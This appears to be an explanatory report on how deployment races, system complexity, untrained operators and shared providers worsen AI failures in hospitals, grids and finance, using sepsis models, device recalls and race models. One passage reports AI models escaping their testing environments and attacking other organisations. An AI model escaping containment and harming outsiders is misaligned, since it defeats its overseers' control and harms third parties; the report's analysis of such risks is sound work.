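# How competition, complexity, untrained operators and shared dependencies worsen AI failures in vital services

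## What counts as an AI failure in a vital service?

A vital service is one whose interruption endangers life, safety or the working of the economy. The usual examples are power, water, health care, payments and air traffic control, which law and official guidance call critical infrastructure. Many of these services now depend in part on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the AI systems are narrow, such as a statistical model that predicts when a pump will wear out. More general systems include large language models, which produce text and computer code, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

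AI failures in these services range from delaying a nurse by two minutes to closing an emergency department. The damage depends partly on the quality of the AI, but also on four conditions around it: commercial pressure to deploy quickly, the complexity of connected systems, operators who lack training for the AI they supervise, and the reliance of many services on the same models and providers. These conditions are risk factors, meaning that they raise the probability or severity of a failure but are not the fault that starts it. For example, a hospital can buy a tool in a hurry and then use it for years without trouble.

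### Failures, roles and risk

An AI failure occurs when an AI system gives a wrong output, takes a harmful action or stops working when someone needs it. Hoffmann (2025) uses the term similarly in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. She sets aside intentional harm, such as misuse and cyberattacks. Among accidents, she counts errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output as AI failures. She separately lists failures of human oversight, in which a supervisor does not catch or overrule a bad output, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but in the wrong setting.

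Those categories are more useful for sorting incidents than for tracing a single one through a hospital or control room, where a wrong output often does damage because somebody accepted it. Hoffmann grants that several mechanisms can operate at once. Some cases are also borderline. If a children's ward installs a model that accurately predicts illness in adults, the system is arguably sound but in the wrong place, while a doctor there would say it gives wrong answers.

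The provider builds or hosts the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the operator is the person who uses or supervises it at work, such as a nurse, a grid controller or an engineer approving a software change. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public page of an expert survey, defines the deployer similarly but groups operators with everyone else who uses or relies on AI. The narrower definition of operator is better for vital services because a hospital can train its nurses but not the public.

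The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) adopt that definition in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They use "risk source" for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A software bug is a risk source, and so is a company's haste in releasing the software, but only the haste is a "risk factor".

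Probability and severity are worth separating because a condition can multiply one without changing the other. For example, triage software ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by how urgently they need care. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a faulty version misranks 2 in every 100 patients, and that a hospital sees 200 patients a day. If the staff notice after one day, the software has misranked 4 patients. If 40 such hospitals run the same version and nobody notices for 30 days, it has misranked 4,800. The vendor is equally likely to release a faulty version in both cases, but the second affects 1,200 times as many patients because the fault went unnoticed for longer and more hospitals shared it.

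### Where AI sits today

Engineers in power stations and waterworks often sort equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from level 0, the devices that touch the physical process, to level 5, the company's business network. The lower levels hold operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control valves, turbines and signals. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

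| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply the data on which engineers train models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Compact models spot anomalies, balance loads or hold the process in a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
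| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that record and manage the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company IT | Language models and agents streamline work; other models analyse plant data and look for threats |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive, while language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5. A model's level affects what its failure can do. A person still has to accept a bad recommendation at level 3 before it takes effect, whereas a bad classification at level 1 may change the process directly. Failures far from the machinery can still damage it, such as when an office system postpones a repair that a pump needs and the pump breaks.

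Hospital AI also ranges from paperwork to decisions about patients, though hospitals have no Purdue levels. In the United States, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the federal health department's technology policy office. The 2024 figure is based on usable answers from 2,080 hospitals. *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (Healthcare Brew, 2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals with such tools used them to forecast how inpatients' health would develop. *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems had predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Generative AI was less common, with 31.5% of hospitals using it in 2024 and another 24.7% planning to adopt it within a year, according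 to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review). These 2024 figures probably understate present use.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, is the fourth survey of AI in finance by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, two UK regulators. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned against comparing the two figures directly because the respondents and scope had changed. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. In a more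 ordinary use, described by the trade body techUK (2026) from an industry panel, a bank's fraud contact centre used AI agents and cut its call handling times to a third, with no rise in fraud.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. Across the economy, larger firms adopted it at more than double the rate of smaller ones. A headline rate also doesn't distinguish a firm that summarises documents with AI from one that screens every payment with it. The share of systems that firms themselves rate as highly material is a better guide to dependence. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, puts that share at around 7%, down from 16% in 2024, although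 the number of such systems rose.

AI can assist air traffic controllers. Image-recognition software can monitor camera images of a runway and signal when a landed aircraft has left it, which helps when cloud hides the ground from the tower. The controller still decides whether the next aircraft may land. If the software wrongly shows the runway as clear, the controller may have only seconds to notice.

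### One failure in four stages

Hoffmann uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the resulting harm. For a vital service, it helps to divide this chain into four stages: someone releases a fault, the fault escapes detection, its effects spread, and people restore the service.

The vendor issues an update that fills in a normal value when a patient's blood pressure is missing from the record. The vendor's engineers tested the update on old records and found no problem, because nurses had eventually entered nearly every blood pressure. The update also causes no problems in the live department on quiet days. But on a busy night, nurses take blood pressures late, and a woman on the edge of septic shock, whose dangerously low pressure nobody has yet measured, ends up in the queue behind a man with a sprained wrist.

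Several people have a chance to catch the fault. The hospital's IT staff could have tested the update on incomplete records before switching it on. The triage nurse can see that the woman is grey and confused, but has forty other patients and a screen showing a low score. A monitoring team, if the hospital has one, looks at monthly averages, in which about 120 misranked patients among 6,000 barely show.

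An AI failure can go undetected for a long time. Hoffmann recounts a real case in which the state of Arkansas used an algorithm to allot hours of home care to people with disabilities. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

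In the imaginary hospital, the effects spread in two ways. Within the hospital, the bed-planning software takes in the triage scores automatically and reserves too few intensive care beds, so by morning the hospital is sending ambulances elsewhere. Engineers call this tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A nurse can question a score on a screen, but nobody is watching the scores pass from one program to the other. The effects also spread between hospitals, because the vendor sent the same update that week to all its customers, including the neighbouring hospital that receives the diverted ambulances.

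Restoration begins when someone connects the bad outcomes with the update. The hospital switches the tool off and uses its fallback, a way to keep the service running without the AI. In this case, nurses rank patients by hand. The vendor withdraws the update, and doctors recheck the patients the tool ranked low. Restoration is faster if the nurses still practise triage without the tool and the hospital can reinstall the old version without waiting for the vendor.

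When a tool stops working completely, everyone notices within seconds, and nearly all the harm depends on how well the department copes until the tool returns. Wrong outputs often do most of their harm before anyone notices them, though the repair may be quick after that.

The four risk factors act at different stages, and most act at more than one:

| Risk factor | Release of the fault | Detection | Spread | Restoration |
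|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deploy quickly | Provider and deployer test less | Deployer puts off monitoring | Little direct effect | Deployer neglects the fallback |
| Complexity | Parts that pass tests alone fail together | Symptoms appear far from the cause | Tight coupling carries the disturbance onward | Engineers take longer to find the cause |
| Untrained operators | An engineer approves a change without knowing what to check | Staff accept a wrong output | Staff do not know which connection to cut | Staff cannot run the service by hand |
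| Shared dependency | Little direct effect | A checking model with the same weakness passes the error | Many services fail together | Deployers wait for one provider, and backups may be down too |

Release mainly determines how likely a failure is, while spread and restoration determine how severe it is. Detection affects both. If the IT staff find the fault before the update goes live, no failure occurs, and if the nurse finds it on the first night, the failure stays small.

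The links in the table come from reasoning about mechanisms, and it takes evidence to establish how strong each one is. Official bodies have drawn several of the same links. CISA and ASD's ACSC, for instance, connect overreliance on AI with missed safety information and lost manual skills, and tighter coupling with a higher risk of cascading failure.

### How researchers arrived at such factors

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) classifies risks that scholars had already proposed. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues searched three academic databases for work on large-scale risks from AI and found 1,781 documents. After they removed duplicates, three researchers independently screened the remaining 1,452. They read 112 closely and kept 86. From those papers they drew up 13 categories of risk, such as loss of control and economic disruption, and 50 sources that could contribute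 to them.

Most of the four factors appear among the 50 under other names. "Dangerous development races" corresponds to competitive pressure. "Risks from network interconnectivity" and "high-speed AI operations" fall under complexity, while "algorithmic monoculture" and "dependency on providers" are forms of shared dependency. The match is weakest for untrained operators, because the list has no entry for missing training. It does include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag. It also includes "combination failures", in which regulatory, management and operational failings jointly produce the harm.

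The list is weak evidence, for reasons Uuk and colleagues state openly. They record what the literature describes without judging whether it is plausible. They did a rapid review for this first version, and a significant portion of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. They also list the sources alphabetically, so the order does not indicate importance. The review does show that scholars had proposed these ideas by 2024.

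The other route was to ask experts for numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries by the Delphi method. Participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each of 24 risks that they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did this once assuming that organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

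Competitive dynamics ranked near the top. With business as usual, its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), falling to 7% with countermeasures. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, explained the high rating to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* by calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", which is roughly what "risk factor" means.

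The 16.6% is easy to misuse because it is an average of beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and not an observed frequency. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The survey question also differs from the one a hospital or a grid company faces. In the survey, "competitive dynamics" means a race among AI developers or states. That definition doesn't cover a hospital that buys a tool because its rival has one, though the developers' race may well have shaped the tool.

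The severity scale creates another mismatch. "Catastrophic" meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while an accident that kills or injures up to 99 people counts as "substantial", the middle level. If misplaced trust in a triage score killed three patients, the failure would be rated "substantial", however serious it was for the hospital. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, the survey's nearest category to a badly prepared operator, ranked only 20th of the 24 risks by severity. It came eighth when the experts instead named the three risks that worried them most, and they rated health care as highly vulnerable to it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect concerns that their scale did not fully capture.

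## How does competition to deploy quickly raise the risk?

Providers race to release AI systems, and deployers such as hospitals, banks and utilities race to adopt them. A provider that launches late may lose customers to competitors. A bank that adopts late may have higher costs than its competitors, or fear that it will. A provider that rushes can send the same fault to all its customers, and a deployer that rushes skips the local checks that might have caught it.

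Competition also gives firms a reason to make better products, so it may not make failures more likely. Whether it does depends largely on who bears the losses when deployment is delayed and when a system causes harm.

### Why firms test too little

A firm that holds back a product for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, but part of the harm that the testing prevents would have fallen on patients, customers and other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch a market failure, and adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

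An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a vendor's new hospital software carries $100 million of expected harm if nobody tests it. Each month of testing removes a fifth of the remaining harm and costs $5 million in delay. The first month prevents $20 million of harm, the second $16 million and the third $12.8 million. The seventh prevents about $5.2 million, barely more than it costs, and an eighth would prevent only $4.2 million. The best choice for society is therefore to test for seven months and accept the remaining $21 million of expected harm.

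Now suppose the vendor bears 30% of the harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The first month of testing saves it $6 million and costs $5 million. The second would save it only $4.8 million, so the vendor stops after one month, leaving $80 million of expected harm. If a rival is about to launch a similar product, each month of delay might cost the vendor $10 million, because hospitals sign with the rival in the meantime. Even the first month of testing then costs more than it saves, so the vendor releases the software untested.

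| Who decides | Share of harm borne | Cost of a month's delay | Months of testing | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100% | $5 million | 7 | $21 million |
| Vendor without a rival | 30% | $5 million | 1 | $80 million |
| Vendor with a rival | 30% | $10 million | 0 | $100 million |
| Vendor with a rival and full liability | 100% | $10 million | 4 | $41 million |

The rival doubles what the vendor loses by delaying, but not what society loses, because hospitals that sign with the rival still get a product and the rival gains the sales that the vendor loses. Seven months therefore remains the right amount of testing. In the last row, a vendor that pays for all the harm still stops testing three months early because it fears losing customers, so liability alone doesn't close the gap.

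One objection to delaying deployment is that people may die in the meantime. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs quick treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A tool that warns doctors earlier could save lives every week it is in use. In the example, if each month's delay cost society $10 million, four months of testing would be best, and if it cost more than $20 million, it would be best not to test at all. But these figures assume that the tool works, which is one of the things testing is meant to establish.

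The vendor may also keep testing after release. If it finds faults quickly and customers install the fixes, an early release does less harm than the table suggests.

Another reply is that reputation and liability reward reliable firms. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, travel agencies use the model in chatbots that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each accident costs the agency money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit of a safer model.

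That result covers only minor errors and depends on accidents being costly to the deployer. A traveller who gets bad advice will probably complain to the agency, but a patient whose sepsis an AI system failed to flag may never learn that software was involved. Competition can therefore encourage safety where customers notice failures and discourage it where they don't. Even if deployers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, that may still be too little to protect the people their systems could harm.

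### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of rivalry among n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

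A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost balance, at se/µ = 1/n, or:

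s = µ/(en)

Every team chooses total safety if µ is at least as large as enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, they choose total safety and the risk disappears.

In the race between the two original teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capabilities, whether or not it also knows its rival's. If the teams know both, the leader can see when its lead is narrow and is tempted to cut safety to stay ahead.

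The model's conditions are much harsher than those in the market for triage software. In the model, the winner takes everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and nobody can repair the product afterwards. Several triage vendors can sell to hospitals at once, and one that launches second can still catch up. But the teams in the model cut safety even though they suffer fully from any disaster they cause, unlike the vendor that bears 30% of the harm. Rivalry alone can therefore lead developers to cut safety.

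A later model, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), adds the effect of reputation. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but those that ignore precautions may be found out and earn nothing. This risk therefore deters teams less when they are less likely to be found out.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that each bear only part of the harm they could cause. When the labs race, they pass through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their research would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario and fitted the model to them, so neither is a finding. The model is more useful for estimating why the risks differ. Competition for customers and leadership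 accounts for 65% or 44% of the difference, depending on the assumed danger, and the rest arises because each lab bears only part of the harm.

Competing firms don't always race. In the theoretical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause while their capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race once those capabilities are far ahead of it.

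*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some evidence from people, based on the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

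The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. They then looked for other patterns and found, in their fullest analysis, that a player's odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often. These patterns fit the idea of a race, but every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

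### How fast providers release and how long they test

Providers now release models quickly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists 338 model releases between January 2025 and October 2026, about 15 a month. They include five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between February and September 2026. A hospital that spent four months testing the February version would have finished with a model two versions out of date.

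The average gap between flagship model releases across seven AI labs fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025, according to Segreto's personal newsletter, *The Release Clock*. The timing of releases suggests that companies watch each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that four leading labs released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI released theirs within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026.

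In 2025 The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a Financial Times investigation, which reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with a later model, o3. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, which makes this one of the few accounts to name competition as the cause. Testers' reports are more direct evidence of reduced testing than frequent releases are, since a small update may need less testing.

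The pressure seems to have continued. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some outside testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Many also shared a single connection with a usage cap, which ruled out large tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security around the company's models. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Haste affected how safely OpenAI ran its tests as well as how long they lasted.

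Short tests can still find obvious weaknesses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside evaluators with little time can try basic prompts and simple attacks. With more time, they can design, debug and run proper experiments, which are more likely to reveal hidden problems but may delay the release.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models and dangers such as hacking. It shows that providers hurry, but gives little indication of how often a hurried release has caused a failure in a hospital or power station.

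### Recalls of medical devices

Data on failures are better for medical devices, because American manufacturers' recalls appear in a public database. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but doesn't have to test the device prospectively on people.

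In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That figure may be inflated, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. But the researchers' survival estimates, which account for this, also show more risk early on, with 3.4% of devices having a recall in their first year, compared with 3.1% over the next two years combined.

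Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

Lee and colleagues reasonably suggest that investors may push public companies to launch faster, but they didn't measure investor pressure or launch speed. Public companies may also sell different products or report faults more diligently.

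A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports the first of those alternatives. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. They recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the software-only devices. Lee and colleagues hadn't adjusted for this difference, so it could explain part of their result if public companies make more of the devices that include hardware.

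Ren and colleagues also found that the link between clinical evidence and recalls weakened once they accounted for other characteristics. In the raw figures, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. But for a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

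Together, the studies show that recalls tend to come early and are probably more common where there is little clinical evidence. These findings are about early deployment, but neither study compares manufacturers that faced strong competition with those that faced little, so the effect of competition remains an inference.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of early adoption in hospitals is the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the risk was high.

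Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied the model to records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly from their doctors.

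The researchers also measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They obtained 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet.

Part of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was not clinically meaningful. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment. Either way, a hospital that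 relied on the fact sheet would have expected a better early warning than its doctors got.

A 2021 STAT News investigation found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives to adopt its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary, that it didn't charge for the sepsis model and that hospitals could use another vendor's instead. It also said that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system using the model and by 7% at another.

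This was a race for adoption in the sense that a provider paid its customers to start using its tools, but it may equally show the effect of too little competition. A hospital that already keeps its records with Epic can switch on Epic's model for free, so it has less reason to compare alternatives. The Michigan results are stronger evidence that hospitals adopted a tool before independent researchers had checked it than that competition was the reason.

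Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. These results were in line with Epic's own figures.

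The new version still produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The right threshold varied from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

### Pressure on deployers

There is less direct evidence of pressure on deployers than on providers. Epic's payments are one documented example, and the growing number of products is a sign of how quickly the market is moving. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts over 400 more FDA-cleared AI devices than Lee and colleagues studied in 2024. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. Competition may be the reason, but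 a small hospital may also lack the staff to validate a tool.

Vital services can also be slow to adopt AI, partly because regulators watch them closely. For example, very few firms in the Bank of England's survey gave AI agents broad autonomy. This caution limits what a faulty system can do, but it doesn't guarantee that someone has tested the system well, as the 510(k) route shows.

Slow adoption also delays improvements. More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the better version and four years after the Michigan study.

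## How does complexity turn small faults into large failures?

An AI system in a hospital or bank runs alongside databases, networks, other software and busy staff. Some faults do damage only when several of these interact, and testing can reveal such a fault only if the testers try that combination. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

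### Perrow's theory

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel made it look as if the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the command to shut it. Maintenance workers had also left valves closed on the backup pumps. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The designers had planned for a stuck valve and for a failed pump, but not for this combination.

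Perrow blames two properties of the system. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. The other is tight coupling, which leaves no time to step in. People can usually cope with either property alone. For example, a university is complex, but its staff have time to sort out a timetable error, and a dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know in advance where the water will go if it breaks. When a system has both properties, operators don't have the time they need to work out what is happening.

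Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both. He called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common. He thought most accidents came from the failure of a single component.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

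A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Ten parts have 45 pairs and 50 parts have 1,225, so five times as many parts make about 27 times as many pairs. An engineer who tests one pair a day would need about six weeks for the smaller system and more than three years for the larger one. Some faults occur only when three parts interact, and 50 parts can form 19,600 groups of three.

Most parts of a real system never affect each other directly, so these figures are upper limits. They show why testers can't try every combination, but not how often an untested one fails.

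Errors also build up over a sequence of steps. Suppose an AI agent does a job in 50 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent finishes the job correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 95%.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of jobs, the agent would finish the other 99% correctly. People and programs also correct errors along the way, which is why many long processes work far better than this calculation suggests.

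### What AI adds

An engineer can usually rerun conventional software on the same input, get the same result and trace it to a line of code. A language model may answer the same request differently the next time, so passing a test is weaker evidence that it works reliably. Engineers also struggle to work out why a model produced an output, because the explanation is spread across a vast number of internal values. Both properties slow the diagnosis of a fault that has already begun to spread.

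An AI model's behaviour can also drift as conditions change. HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems* describes a hypothetical maintenance model on a power grid that starts flagging more transformers when the season changes. Engineers think the transformers are in worse condition, but only the pattern of sensor readings has changed. The article attributes such changes to models that reorganise themselves in use. A model that its provider never updates can also start flagging more transformers when current readings no longer resemble those it learned from.

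AI agents add another kind of interaction when they act on one another's outputs. For example, a personnel agent that registers a new employee may prompt one agent to grant computer access and another to set up pay. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six ways a group can fail, which the table illustrates with invented hospital examples.

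| Failure mode | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Other agents build on one agent's error | A records agent enters a weight in pounds as kilograms, and a pharmacy agent more than doubles the dose |
| Communication failure | Agents misinterpret messages, lose information or get stuck in a loop | One agent marks a patient "ready" to go home, and another treats the bed as already empty |
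| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | A checking agent misses the same drug interaction as the prescribing agent |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of checking independently | Two reviewing agents endorse the first agent's wrong reading of a scan |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent works from false assumptions about what another knows or aims for | A staffing agent leaves out a nurse shortage that the bed agent has no other way to detect |
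| Mixed motives | Agents that each meet their own target do badly together | An emergency agent shortens its queue by filling the beds that a surgical agent needs |

Reid and colleagues consider only agents controlled by one organisation. They expect coordination to be harder when, say, a hospital's agents deal with a supplier's. They identify and analyse failure modes but don't estimate how much harm each one does. A deployer can use the list to decide what to test for, and they recommend starting with simulations and raising the stakes gradually.

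Public accounts of real incidents provide firmer evidence about how faults spread. An AI system was central to each of the three best-documented cases from late 2025, though none involved a group of agents like this one.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A "feature file" lists the traits the model uses for scoring. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

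At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable, according to the company's account published that day (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the feature file didn't specify which database to read, so with the new permissions it picked up a second set of the same columns. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

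The software that routes traffic had a limit of 200 features, which engineers had set to manage memory. The oversized file crashed the newer version, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, as if it came from a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

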